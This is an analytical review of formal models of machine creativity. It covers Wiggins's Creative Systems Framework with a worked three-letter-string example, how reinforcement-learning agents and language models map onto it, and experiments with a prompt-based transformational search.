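Wiggins and Forth illustrate these conditions with a live coder, a musician who performs by writing and altering a program while it plays. N describes the live-coded music the musician can imagine. Conceptual uninspiration would mean that the musician doesn't like any of it, which Wiggins and Forth think unlikely. Generative uninspiration is more realistic, and means that the program never produces anything the musician likes, so the musician has to rewrite it. In perfect aberration, the program produces music the musician had never imagined, and the musician likes all of it and widens N. Productive aberration takes more thought,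 because the musician has to work out which features of the unexpected music to keep.

Wiggins chose the negative word "aberration" to reflect the hostility that often greets changes to an accepted style. In the framework, though, aberration is the main source of improvement. Wiggins argues that an agent that never leaves a finite space will eventually stagnate, and that aberration should prompt it to change its rules.

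The remedies assume that the agent can learn rules from examples. In productive aberration, the valued concepts outside the space serve as positive examples for N, and the worthless ones serve as negative examples for both N and Q. Wiggins leaves open what the positive examples for Q should be, but warns that the obvious choice, everything that N accepts, may coach the agent too directly and restrict what it can create, because it trains Q to match N.

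Two of these definitions are ambiguous. Lahikainen and colleagues point out that Ritchie's version of hopeless uninspiration does not make clear whether P or the whole of U contains nothing valued. If only P contains nothing valued, a designer can widen it, for instance by letting a program that writes limericks write other verse too. If the whole of U contains nothing valued, the designer can only change V.

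Wiggins's definition of generative uninspiration is ambiguous. In the verbal description, the agent cannot find valued concepts within the conceptual space, but the formula covers everything the agent can reach, inside the space or outside it. Ritchie follows the formula, and the table is based on it too.

*Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) suggests using these categories to tell apart the failures of large language and vision models, since a model that cannot solve a problem at all needs a different response from one whose search is at fault. This only works if we can say which concepts belong to each set, which is very hard for a large model but easy for a small enough universe.

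### A worked example

Let the universe be the 27 three-letter strings over A, B and C, ignoring the empty concept. N accepts the palindromes, which are the strings whose first and last letters match. There are nine, because the first and middle letters can each be any of the three. Under V, the valuable strings are the six with three different letters: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA.

No palindrome has three different letters, so the conceptual space contains no valued strings. This is conceptual uninspiration, and we can derive it without knowing how the agent searches. It is not hopeless uninspiration, because the universe contains six valued strings.

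Two agents could both start at AAA and change one letter at each step, but the first can change only the last letter, while the second can change the last or the middle letter.

| | Changes the last letter | Changes the last or middle letter |
|---|---|---|
| Strings reached | 3 | 9 |
| In the conceptual space | 1 (AAA) | 3 (AAA, ABA, ACA) |
| Aberrant | 2 (AAB, AAC) | 6 (AAB, AAC, ABB, ABC, ACB, ACC) |
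| Aberrant and valued | 0 | 2 (ABC, ACB) |
| Type of aberration | pointless | productive |

The last-letter agent also suffers from generative uninspiration, since nothing it reaches is valued. For the two-letter agent, Wiggins's formula and his description in words give different results. The agent is not uninspired under the formula, because it finds ABC and ACB, but it is under the description, because both strings lie outside the space. The formula is more useful here, since it would be odd to tell an agent that has found two good strings to look elsewhere.

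Our conclusions also depend on how many steps the agents take. After one step the two-letter agent has reached only AAA, AAB, AAC, ABA and ACA, none of which is valued. It needs two steps to reach ABC. If we stopped both agents after one step, we would conclude that both were uninspired and that their aberrations were pointless.

Ritchie proposes comparing search rules by the average or the highest score of the concepts they reach. If a string scores 1 when V values it and 0 otherwise, then after two steps the two-letter agent has a highest score of 1 and an average of 2/9, while the last-letter agent scores 0 on both. But the two agents have the same average conformity to N, because exactly a third of the strings that each reaches are palindromes. So we can't use average conformity, which a critic might notice first, to tell which agent finds anything worthwhile.

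An agent that conformed perfectly would do no better. If it changed only the middle letter, it would reach AAA, ABA and ACA, which are all palindromes. It would never produce an aberration, so it would never find a valued string, since the space contains none. An agent has to leave such a space to find anything valued.

Wiggins's remedy for the two-letter agent is to extend N just enough to accept ABC and ACB, which enlarges the space from 9 strings to 11 and ends the conceptual uninspiration. Whether the agent would learn exactly this extension depends on how it represents N. If it could describe strings only by their pattern of repeated letters, accepting ABC would mean accepting every string with three different letters. The space would grow to 15 and include four new strings that the agent had never reached, those that begin with B or C.

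The remedy also requires changing Q so that the agent stops producing AAB, AAC, ABB and ACC. One way is to have the agent change the middle letter first and then replace the last letter with the one it hasn't used. It would then reach AAA, ABA, ACA, ABC and ACB, all of which the enlarged N accepts. The agent would produce no more aberrations, so nothing would prompt it to change its rules again, and it would never reach BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA. In this case, Wiggins's remedy would cause the stagnation that Wiggins warned about.

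### Value, thresholds and novelty

These results are exact because we could state V in one phrase. For poems or paintings we usually can't, and the CSF doesn't help, because Wiggins deliberately put off the question of what V should contain. Wiggins and Forth add that V might represent the agent's own judgement, the combined judgement of others or some objective measure. The choice can change the diagnosis, because a program that regularly meets its own standards may never produce anything its audience likes.

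Miller and Jhala, in *An observer-oriented theory of creativity for the evaluation of creative systems*, try to fill the gap with the general aesthetic qualities of balance, symmetry and readability. They rely on two earlier experiments. In one, people recruited online compared greyscale landscape pictures from a computer game, and researchers trained a model on each person's choices. The model predicted well for people who consistently preferred the same features, and poorly for the rest. In the other, researchers used motion capture to record people playing a dance game, and found that the three qualities were good indicators of independent observers' judgements of the dancers' skill.

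Miller and Jhala describe these as pilot results. The results support using such qualities in a value rule for pictures or dance, but symmetry seems unlikely to help anyone value a joke. The picture experiment also suggests that V should differ from person to person, and that for some people a stable V may not exist.

The thresholds cause a different problem. N and V can give any score from 0 to 1, but uninspiration and aberration are defined as either present or absent, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff. Wiggins sets it at 0.5 without giving a reason. Lahikainen and colleagues note that such yes-or-no verdicts go against Boden's advice to ask how creative an idea is and in what way, instead of whether it is creative.

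The string example shows how much the diagnosis can depend on the threshold. Suppose V scores a string by its number of different letters divided by three, so that AAA scores 1/3, ABA scores 2/3 and ABC scores 1. With a threshold of 0.7, only the six strings with three different letters are valued, and the diagnoses above still hold. With a threshold of 0.5, 24 of the 27 strings are valued, including six of the palindromes. The conceptual uninspiration disappears, and the last-letter agent goes from pointless aberration to perfect aberration, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Later versions let the analyst choose the thresholds, which is more flexible but no less arbitrary. It would be safer to report the diagnosis for a range of thresholds and trust only what stays the same across them.

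The CSF has no component for novelty, which is an odd omission from a theory of creativity. Wiggins divides the conceptual space into discovered and undiscovered concepts, and Ritchie separates discoveries from the starting set, but neither division appears in the definitions of failure. The poetry program that changes one word in a template can write about a hundred good poems, so by these definitions it is never uninspired, even when it has written all of them and can only repeat itself.

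Lahikainen and colleagues leave open the possibility of including novelty in V, but V as Ritchie defines it gives each concept a fixed score, whereas a poem stops being novel once the agent has written it. A novelty rule must therefore take the agent's history into account. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) uses the simplest such rule, counting an artefact as novel if the agent has not met it before. Miller and Jhala measure novelty against an observer, who is likely to find a concept creative if it lies in the creator's conceptual space but outside the observer's own.

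Miller and Jhala then incorrectly claim that the two spaces overlap only if the creator and the observer share a rule. Suppose the creator's only rule is "palindromes" and the observer's only rule is "strings that begin with A". They share no rule, but both accept AAA, ABA and ACA. To predict what will be new to an observer, we therefore have to compare what the rules accept, not just the rules themselves.

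*Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework* (Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo, 2020) offers the fullest repair. It adds a separate novelty function that depends on the agent's history, and lets the analyst choose the thresholds for acceptability and value. It also describes what happens inside Q, which Wiggins had treated as a black box. At each step the agent observes where it is and then chooses an action. To choose, it may assess its position, discard irrelevant actions and predict the results of the others.

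Linkola and colleagues also separate a concept, which is an idea inside the agent, from an artefact, which expresses the idea in the outside world. The agent scores the concept, the artefact and the fit between them. For example, a picture of a bird can express the idea of freedom, but a picture of a penguin does so less elegantly. Finally, they add criteria for when the agent should stop, either to present its work or to start afresh. The original CSF lacked these criteria, which a real program needs.

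These additions make the framework better at describing actual programs, but the analyst has to specify much more. In the string example, one sentence each was enough to define N, V and Q. The version by Linkola and colleagues requires scores for acceptability, value and novelty, each in three parts, as well as a set of actions and a model of their effects. This seems worthwhile for someone building an agent, but the four-part version is easier to use for someone who only wants to know whether an agent can reach anything good.

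### Choosing a transformation

The most serious difficulty is that the CSF can show that an agent should change its rules without showing how. Wiggins raises this problem when discussing generative uninspiration. To improve Q, the agent needs an example of a valued concept to aim for, but it is uninspired because it hasn't found one. Wiggins sees no clear way to choose the example except at random or with an "oracle", an outside source of the answer. The oracle might be a human user or, if feasible, an exhaustive search of the conceptual space. Wiggins and Forth restated the problem in 2018 without offering a solution.

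The last-letter agent is in this position because it has reached AAA, AAB and AAC, and none of them is valued. The remedy for pointless aberration is to stop producing AAB and AAC, which would leave the agent with only AAA. The remedy for conceptual uninspiration is to change N, but nothing the agent has found indicates what N should accept. A person who could see all 27 strings would tell the agent to change a second letter.

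An exhaustive search of the conceptual space wouldn't help here, because the space contains nothing valued, but changing the agent's rules at random would. There are eight possible choices of which positions the agent may change, from none to all three, and the four that include at least two positions all lead from AAA to a valued string. But six of the 27 strings in this universe are valued, whereas hardly any sequences of words are good poems, so an agent that wrote poems and changed its rules at random would probably take a very long time to improve.

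The same problem arises for changes to the conceptual space. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) gives the example of an agent in a grid world that has to keep a switch pressed. The solution is to push a box onto the switch, but the agent won't find it while it represents its actions only as moves. If it instead represents the forces that its actions apply, it can find the solution. Choosing this representation is easy for someone who already knows the solution, but the survey says that identifying the right transformation remains a challenging problem.

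Ritchie suggests guiding the meta-level search with criteria for judging a program's output, such as the share of its untypical products that are good. The agent would have to apply these criteria using its own N and V, because it has no access to human judgements while it runs. It could then choose between two search rules after trying both, but the criteria would not determine which rules to try. Ritchie also doubts whether such criteria would be realistic in a working program, and leaves open whether anyone would build one with two separate levels.

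### Curiosity as a reason to change

Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015), offer a partial answer, in which the agent's own surprise determines when it changes its rules and where it looks next. They make four additions to the CSF:

- The agent turns each concept into an external artefact and then perceives it afresh, so that its own work can surprise it.
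- Its search starts from everything it has observed, including other agents' artefacts.
- The conceptual space becomes a set of probable concepts, in which N gives the likelihood of meeting each one.
- The agent also has a level of confidence in each of these likelihoods.

Once likelihood and confidence are separated, an unlikely artefact is inexplicable if the agent had little confidence in its prediction, and unexpected if the agent was confident and wrong. Grace and Maher illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that learns from recipes posted online and writes its own. If the program has seen very few recipes, a dish that cooks for eight hours is inexplicable, and the program learns that such cooking times exist. If it has seen many Western recipes and is confident that ginger goes into sweet baked goods, a recipe for ginger-and-soy chicken is unexpected.

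An unexpected artefact can set off what Grace and Maher call specific curiosity, a search for more artefacts that are surprising in the same way. The agent identifies the rules in N that led to its wrong prediction and temporarily replaces its general preference for novelty with a preference for artefacts that violate those rules. In their example, the program encounters chicken paprikash, which puts curry-like spices into a sauce thickened with flour and fat, where it had predicted herbs, stock or cheese. It then tries other unusual ingredients in such sauces, such as chocolate, and unusual preparations of curry, such as baking it in a pie. If any of these turn out well, the agent changes N again, this time as a result of a deliberate search.

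Grace and Maher base this on studies of human designers. In one, architects noticed unexpected features in their own sketches and reformulated the task in response, which led to further discoveries. This is reasonable evidence that surprise and reformulation prompt each other in people. But the recipe program is hypothetical, and Grace and Maher report no test of whether the same cycle helps a machine.

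Grace and Maher's version also changes the meaning of transformation. N is now one agent's learned expectations, whereas Wiggins treated it as a shared standard, so a beginner transforms N every time it learns something basic about cooking. They accept this and don't count such learning as creative. They call a valued but unplanned surprise serendipitous, and reserve the term "intentional creativity" for what the agent finds through specific curiosity. These labels still depend on thresholds that someone has to choose, because an artefact is unexpected if its likelihood is close to 0 and the agent's confidence is close to 1.

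Researchers also disagree about where novelty belongs. Grace and Maher put the preference for novelty in Q, as part of how the agent searches. Linkola and colleagues argue that a search rule can encourage novelty, but that judging it belongs to evaluation. Linkola and colleagues' placement is more useful for diagnosing failure. An agent that keeps producing the same good poem will eventually become uninspired by its own standards if novelty counts in the evaluation, but its repetition will never count as uninspiration if novelty affects only Q.

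Specific curiosity reduces the need for an oracle, because the agent can use a surprise to decide when to change Q and roughly where to look. Suppose the last-letter agent is confident that strings are palindromes, and then sees another agent produce ABC. ABC violates the rule that the last letter should match the first, so the curious agent searches the other strings that aren't palindromes. Five of those 17 strings are valued, or 29%. If the agent had chosen at random from all 26 strings other than ABC, its chance of finding a valued one would have been only 19%.

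However, the improvement depends on where the valued strings happen to be. Curiosity leads an agent towards strings that break the same expectation, but V determines whether any of them are good. If palindromes had been the valued strings, the same surprise would have led the agent to the 17 strings, none of which would have had value.

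## Applying the description to reinforcement-learning agents and language models

The agents that rewrote strings were easy to diagnose because we chose their N, V and Q ourselves. When engineers build a program that acts in a sequence of steps, they usually describe its task instead as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set of states, S, such as the positions in a board game
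- a set of actions, A, such as the moves
- transition probabilities, T, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state
- a reward function, R, which attaches a number to each transition, such as 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other

The agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, often with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect starting from that state. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error.

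Lahikainen and colleagues wanted a fixed translation that would turn any MDP and policy into a CSF system. People already call programs such as AlphaGo creative, but mostly by intuition, so they may overestimate a program's creativity or overlook it. With a fixed translation, a researcher could check for uninspiration or aberration in any system that engineers have described as an MDP, without interpreting each one from scratch.

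They first considered a simpler model, the Markov process, but it has only states and transition probabilities, and neither can serve as V the way rewards can. They also decided to count only changes that the agent makes itself. The agent can't redefine the states or the rewards, as a designer can, so any transformation has to come from a change in its policy.

### Eleven candidates for a concept

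The main choice is which part of the MDP should count as a concept. Lahikainen and colleagues considered eleven candidates and kept three: states, transitions and trajectories. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions.

| Candidates they dropped | Reason |
|---|---|
| Policies; learning algorithms; the algorithms' settings; algorithms together with their settings | Searching through these resembles the CSF's meta-level, which leaves it unclear what the lower level would be |
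| Actions | Many MDPs have so few actions that the agent would soon exhaust them |
| Rewards; combinations of state, action and reward | A reward does not seem like an idea |
| State–action pairs | Transitions are similar, and T and R both apply to them directly |

They acknowledge that they chose largely by intuition, and they aimed for a small but varied set. Dropping policies mattered most, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm is itself a search for a good policy.

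### States, transitions and trajectories

Each of the three remaining candidates leads to a different CSF system. In all of them, Q follows the policy for one step, and any change to the policy is a Q-transformation.

| | States | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 if the state belongs to S, otherwise 0 | Probability of the action times probability of the outcome | Product of these probabilities along the trajectory |
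| V | Agent's estimate of the state's value | Reward | Agent's estimate of the last state's value |
| N-transformation | Impossible | A policy change that moves a transition across the threshold α | A policy change that moves a trajectory across α |
| Aberration | Impossible | Experiencing a transition that scores α or less | Experiencing a trajectory that scores α or less |

In the state mapping, the conceptual space is S. Every action leads to another member of S, so the agent can't leave the space and there are no aberrations. The agent also can't add states to S, which rules out N-transformation. A chess program, for example, only reaches chess positions and never adds a square to the board.

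Uninspiration is still possible. If the agent cannot reach any state it values highly enough, its policy may be bad or its estimates wrong. If no state in S passes the threshold β, the fault is probably in the estimates or in β. Lahikainen and colleagues suggest that a small change, replacing S with the agent's current model of the state space, would make N-transformation possible. A robot that discovered a door would then enlarge its conceptual space.

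In the transition mapping, a transition is acceptable if the agent is likely to experience it. This differs greatly from Wiggins's use of N to represent what a community agrees on. Lahikainen and colleagues defend the mapping by noting that Boden describes a conceptual space as a style of thinking, and that a policy is a habitual way of responding to situations. The mapping is reasonable for a personal style, but it gives odd results for an agent without strong habits. If an agent chooses equally among 13 actions, none of its transitions can score more than 1/13, or about 0.077. With α at 0.08, its conceptual space is empty and everything it does is an aberration.

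The choice of mapping also affects how we classify famous examples. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) treats AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished Go experts in 2016, as exploratory because it followed the rules of the game. The move is also exploratory under the state mapping. Under the transition mapping, we can't say whether the move was an aberration without knowing how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

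The trajectory mapping has a problem with long trajectories, because each step multiplies the score by another probability. If every step has a probability of 0.5, the score falls to 0.0625 after four steps. With α at 0.08, at most 12 trajectories of any given length can belong to the space, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Lahikainen and colleagues let the probabilities change as the agent observes each new state, which rules out some trajectories and makes others more likely. But the conceptual space then changes as the agent moves through it, even if the agent has learned nothing.

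### Four criteria for choosing a mapping

Lahikainen and colleagues worked out four quality criteria after constructing the mappings, and used them to find faults in their own work.

- **Similarity in meaning to Boden's theory.** The state mapping does badly here, because it excludes the rule changes that Boden considered the deepest cases of creativity.
- **Similarity in function to the CSF.** Q is supposed to take N into account. In the state mapping it has no need to, since every state is acceptable. In the other two, N depends on transition probabilities that the agent seldom knows. These two mappings also make it impossible to change N without changing Q, whereas the CSF treats them as independent.
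- **Compatibility between the frameworks.** V has to lie between 0 and 1, but rewards can be any number, and Lahikainen and colleagues leave open how to rescale them.
- **Applicability to diverse systems.** The state mapping's N is all or nothing, which doesn't suit systems with fuzzy states.

The choice of rescaling can change which rewards count as valued. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and β is 0.5. If we divide by the largest reward, a reward of 1 becomes 0.1 and doesn't count as valued. If we use the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, the same reward becomes 0.73 and counts. Two researchers could therefore agree on the mapping and still disagree about whether an agent was uninspired.

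### Is a policy update a transformation?

Suppose an agent in a certain state can take action a or b. Action a, taken with probability 0.9, always leads to the same unrewarded outcome. Action b, taken with probability 0.1, leads equally often to two outcomes, only one of them rewarded. Under the transition mapping with α at 0.08, the transition through a scores 0.9 and lies in the conceptual space, while each transition through b scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lies outside it. The agent shows conceptual uninspiration in this small world because its conceptual space contains nothing rewarded. If it has experienced both outcomes of b, it also shows productive aberration.

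Whether the agent has experienced both outcomes is partly luck, so two copies of the same agent can get different diagnoses. After 20 visits to the state, there is a 40% chance that it has experienced both, a 24% chance that it has met only the rewarded outcome (perfect aberration), a 24% chance that it has met only the unrewarded one (pointless aberration), and a 12% chance that it has never tried b.

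If the agent then learns from the reward and raises the probability of b to 0.2, both transitions through b score 0.1 and enter the space. The transition through a falls to 0.8 and stays in the space. The conceptual uninspiration ends, the aberrations disappear, and the update counts as both a Q-transformation and an N-transformation.

It is less clear whether the update counts as transformational creativity. Lahikainen and colleagues first require a transformation to add a new valued concept, either to what the agent can reach or to the conceptual space. The update meets this requirement because the rewarded transition is new to the space. But when they apply the idea to transitions, they require the agent to find new rewarded transitions, and this agent may have already found the only one.

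Calling this update transformational seems wrong in any case. Reinforcement-learning algorithms routinely raise the probability of actions that led to reward. Boden reserved the term for changes that make previously impossible ideas possible, and the agent could already get this reward, on average once in every 20 visits.

The 0.08 threshold adds to the problem. Raising b from 0.159 to 0.161 counts as an N-transformation because it moves b's transitions from just below the threshold to just above it, although nobody watching the agent would notice. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.9 reverses the agent's habits but doesn't count as one, because all three transitions score above the threshold both before and after.

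Requiring the probability to rise from zero would be closer to Boden's meaning. But many learning methods never set an action's probability to exactly zero, so agents that use them could never count as transforming anything.

It would be better to measure how much else the change makes possible. *Transformational Creativity in Science* takes this approach to scientific theories, where changes to the axioms have the most potential. In an MDP, the closest thing to an axiom may be an action that leads to many states the agent would otherwise rarely visit. The transition mapping doesn't capture this, because it scores each transition as if the agent were already in the first of its two states. It treats b the same whether b leads to a dead end or to a thousand new states. The trajectory mapping does better, since doubling the probability of b doubles the probability of every trajectory that passes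 through it once.

Lahikainen and colleagues say the effect of the thresholds still needs investigation, and they leave a formal meta-level and tests on existing systems to future work. Until someone does this work, it would be safer to treat a change in N as necessary for transformational creativity than as sufficient.

### Hierarchical agents and insight

Colin, Belpaeme and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning as creative problem solving*, used policies as concepts, a choice that Lahikainen and colleagues later rejected. Their V is a policy's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and their Q is the learning method that produces new policies from old ones. They set N to 1 for every policy because they doubted that practical problem-solving needs a standard of acceptability separate from value. No policy therefore lies outside the conceptual space, which means that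 there are no aberrations and that conceptual uninspiration is the same as hopeless uninspiration.

Colin and colleagues were interested in insight, when a person gets stuck on a problem and suddenly sees it differently. They looked for a machine counterpart in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds up reusable skills called options. Each option has a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule for when it stops. It can also have its own representation of the world, which leaves out features that don't matter for that skill. They treat learning within one option as exploration, and switching to another after repeated failure as a search at the meta-level.

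They give the example of an agent that has to reach a dot on the far side of a wall. One option represents the world only by coordinates, so the agent can't perceive the wall and keeps bumping into it while adjusting its policy. Another option follows walls, and the agent using it succeeds immediately.

The switch is a better candidate for transformation than the update to b, because it changes what the agent perceives and therefore everything it can learn next. Although the agent already had the second option, Colin and colleagues argue that the novelty lies in applying an unlikely skill to a new problem and then adapting it. This describes much human insight fairly well, but an agent whose options all ignored walls would remain stuck however often it switched. It would have to discover a new option to escape, and they list option discovery as an open problem.

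Another open problem is how long the agent should persevere. If it switches whenever another option looks slightly better, it may go back and forth without making progress, but if it waits too long, it wastes time on an approach that isn't working.

Colin and colleagues argue for the parallel between human insight and hierarchical learning by comparing their properties. They don't test it in an experiment, and in 2016 they knew of no artificial agent that showed insight like that of primates or crows. In *Intentions and Creative Insights* (2020), Colin continued the work with a reinforcement-learning model called the actor-critic-intention architecture.

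They also treat the CSF as a definition of creativity, under which a computer that found a brilliant solution by trying every possibility would not be creative. Ritchie warned against this kind of definition.

### Adding actions to the CSF

Linkola and colleagues worked in the other direction and imported the MDP's actions, transition probabilities and policy into the CSF's search rule, which lets them describe quite different agents in the same terms. For instance, a Q-learning agent chooses actions according to how well they worked in the past, while an agent using Monte Carlo tree search uses a model to predict where its actions will lead. Prediction is especially useful when mistakes are serious or irreversible, as when a robot paints on canvas.

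They don't adopt the MDP's idea of an optimal policy, because creativity has no universal standard of optimality. An agent may have to trade novelty against value, and may reasonably change the balance as it works.

Their framework also lets the agent detect when it is uninspired. Wiggins's generative uninspiration depends on everything the agent could ever reach, which the agent usually can't know. Linkola and colleagues instead give the agent a "time leniency", m, which is the number of steps allowed without success. The agent concludes that it is uninspired when all its evaluations over at least m steps have fallen below its threshold.

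We can apply this to the agent with actions a and b by counting each visit to the state as a step and the reward as the evaluation. With b at 0.1, the agent gets a reward on 5% of visits. If m is 20, the agent concludes that it is uninspired after 21 unrewarded visits in a row, and the chance that this happens on its first 21 visits is 34%. With b at 0.2, the chance falls to 11%. Wiggins's formula never classes the agent as uninspired, because the agent can reach a reward. The agent's own judgment is less accurate than the formula but more useful, because the agent can act on it.

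### Language models as agents

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can describe this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition is certain, because the model simply adds the token to the text, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The three mappings then give very different results:

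- With states as concepts, every sequence of tokens belongs to the conceptual space, so the model can never produce an aberration or transform its space.
- With transitions as concepts and α at 0.08, at most 12 tokens are acceptable at any point. Any less likely word is an aberration, and training that lifts one word above the threshold is an N-transformation.
- With trajectories as concepts, measured from the first token, almost any text longer than a few words falls outside the space, even a very dull one.

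None of these spaces is much like what a critic means by conventional poetry. The choice of mapping can also determine whether a language model counts as able to transform its space. The model can never do so under the first mapping, but does so continually during training under the second.

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish the creativity of an agent's individual actions from that of its final product. A chef might invent a new way to cut carrots without improving the stew, and ordinary steps can add up to a creative product. They also argue informally that language-model agents cannot transform a conceptual space. They acknowledge that agents could in theory change the space by writing their own tools, but argue that these tools come from the same model of human language and so have the same limits.

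This reply doesn't follow from each step being ordinary. If a model takes ten steps, each with a probability of 0.5, every step is ordinary, but the whole sequence has a probability of less than one in a thousand. A tool takes hundreds of tokens to write, so it could be very unusual as a whole. Most unusual sequences are worthless, so Franceschelli and Musolesi may still be right that models seldom find the valuable ones.

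They also make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from human patterns. This exception could be large, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to fine-tune models for goals such as correctness, which don't require imitating anyone.

Testing the claim would be difficult. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention tests in which a system learns from examples in a space with n dimensions and has to extend them to a space with n + 1. Someone would have to design the larger space for every new application, and Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that designing it is itself a transformational task. They think this problem may be unsolvable, and that the best evidence would be an agent that invented something like a new artistic style or a new geometry.

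### Searching for new rules with a prompt

Few researchers have applied the CSF itself to trained models, and *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) still calls transformational creativity understudied. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) comes closest to implementing Wiggins's meta-level, but it builds on Boden's definitions rather than the CSF.

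Their system prompts a language model to search in one of three ways. In the combinational search, the model borrows a mechanism from a distant problem. In the exploratory search, it varies existing solutions while keeping the rules fixed. In the transformational search, it looks for new rules before it looks for solutions:

1. The model lists the assumptions behind a problem and separates those it may change from the fixed requirements.
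2. It proposes five altered sets of rules, for example by removing, relaxing or inverting an assumption.
3. It discards any set that changes the goal, makes the problem easier or fails to open up new solutions.
4. It restates the problem under the altered rules that remain, and searches for solutions.

In CSF terms, the first three steps search for a new N, and the fourth explores the new space. This partly solves the CSF's problem of choosing a transformation, because the model's general knowledge acts as the oracle that suggests which rules to try.

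Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tested the system on three design problems: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, reducing peak demand for electricity, and bringing social groups together. Each method used GPT-4o to produce ten solutions per problem. Ten PhD students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness. The creativity score is the average of these two ratings. For comparison, the students also rated solutions from two newer models that received a single prompt.

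| | Bridge | Electricity | Social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational search | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Best other method using GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, single prompt | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The transformational search ranked first on two problems, but the margins are small given only ten solutions each. An automatic judge also scored it above the other GPT-4o methods on those two problems, although the judge's novelty scores correlated only weakly with the students' (0.22). On the social problem, both newer models did much better without special search.

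The transformational search did worse on HypoArena, a benchmark on which models propose scientific hypotheses from source documents. Over 100 tasks with Qwen3-14B, it won 17% of its comparisons with other methods and ranked sixth of seven, while the exploratory search won 33% and ranked first. In a check of ten tasks, the transformational search used about five times as many tokens as the exploratory one. With GLM-4-9B, the transformational search came last and a single plain prompt came first. HypoArena mainly rewards hypotheses that stay close to the evidence, so it may be poorly suited to testing a search that changes rules, but scientists would usually want hypotheses that stay close to the evidence too.

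The most relevant experiment removed the rule changes and kept the rest of the search. A judge preferred the full version in 54% of comparisons. If we treat the 100 tasks as independent, a judge choosing at random would favor the full version at least that often roughly one time in five, so this is weak evidence that changing the rules helped.

One reason may be that the model stated new rules without following them. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani measured how much of the wording of the altered rules survived at each stage. On tasks where the transformational search beat a standard tree search, the overlap was 0.75 in the restated problem but only 0.13 in the final hypothesis. On the other tasks it was 0.83 and 0.16. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, since a hypothesis can follow a rule without repeating it. But they also examined the 12 worst failures in which the model had applied a rule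 change. They judged that the change was reasonable in seven of them, but the model had failed to turn it into a competitive hypothesis, and that the change was poor in the other five.

In one failed case, about the number of ant species, the model altered the rules but then, instead of using them, objected that fossils were incomplete and sampling was uneven. The researchers kept the altered rules but required the model to derive a consequence from them before answering. It then proposed that the number of species depends on how early ants colonised a region, and its average rank rose from seventh to 2.5. This suggests that the altered rules contained something useful that the model had not used, although this is only one case, chosen because it had failed.

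The MDP helps explain why stating a rule may change so little. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, so a new prompt changes the model's state but not its policy. On this reading, the transformational search does not transform the model. If we instead treat the model and its prompt as a single agent, a new prompt changes the agent's policy only as much as it changes the probabilities of what the model writes.

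N should therefore describe what the model accepts or produces, and the rule in the prompt is only a hypothesis about that. Suppose a model has been writing palindromes, and we tell it that its strings no longer have to be palindromes. If 95 of its next 100 strings are still palindromes, its conceptual space has hardly changed. A researcher could run the same check on the transformational search by generating many solutions under the old and new rules and counting how many break the old rules.

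Even a rule change that takes effect can fail to serve the original goal. One of the transformational solutions to the bridge problem treats drivers as players in a game and uses a Nash equilibrium as the schedule, meaning that no driver could cross sooner by changing strategy alone. But the task was to minimise the average delay, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that, since a central schedule might still get everyone across sooner. The model was supposed to reject any rule change that altered the goal, but it was judging changes it had proposed itself.

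## Modelling groups of creative agents and non-human audiences

The language model that turned a traffic schedule into a game was the only judge of its own rule changes. Most human creators have editors, rivals and audiences. In 1988 the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi proposed the systems model, which treats these people as part of creativity itself. An individual produces something new, a "field" of experts decides whether to accept it, and a "domain" preserves what they accept so that others can learn from it. To model this, we need to describe agents that respond to one another's work.

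### The seven parts of a creative system

Velardo and Vallati offer such a description under the name General Creativity, which covers work for any audience, human or not. They extend the CSF and define a creative system as seven parts:

| Part | What it is | Compared with the CSF |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact space | Every possible finished artefact | Wiggins's universe also contains unfinished ideas |
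| Memory | Every artefact the agent has observed, by itself or others | New |
| Internal constraints | Limits the agent can't change, such as a human's range of hearing | New |
| External constraints | Rules the agent can change, such as those it learned from its culture | Do some of the work of N |
| Generation operator | Produces an artefact from the two sets of constraints | Replaces Q |
| Evaluation operator | Judges an artefact positive, negative or undecidable, with a strength from 0 to 1 | Extends V |
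| Update operator | Changes the external constraints, generation or evaluation in response to an artefact | Replaces the meta-level search |

Memory is the most useful addition because it lets the agent judge whether an artefact is new to it, which the original CSF could not express. The undecidable verdict is also useful because it lets an agent have no opinion about something it cannot perceive, such as a piece of ultrasonic music for a human listener. The CSF gives every concept a score, even one that the agent could never perceive.

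The framework has no separate rule for acceptability, because the external constraints restrict both what an agent makes and how it evaluates. As a result, it loses the ability to describe aberration.

The mathematics has a more basic fault. Velardo and Vallati model generation as a function that takes the constraints and returns one artefact. They define everything an agent could make as what results from applying this function infinitely many times "with the very same input". But a function always returns the same output for the same input, so every agent could make exactly one artefact. Their notation is for iterating a function, which normally means feeding each output back in, but that wouldn't work here because the function returns an artefact and takes constraints as input.

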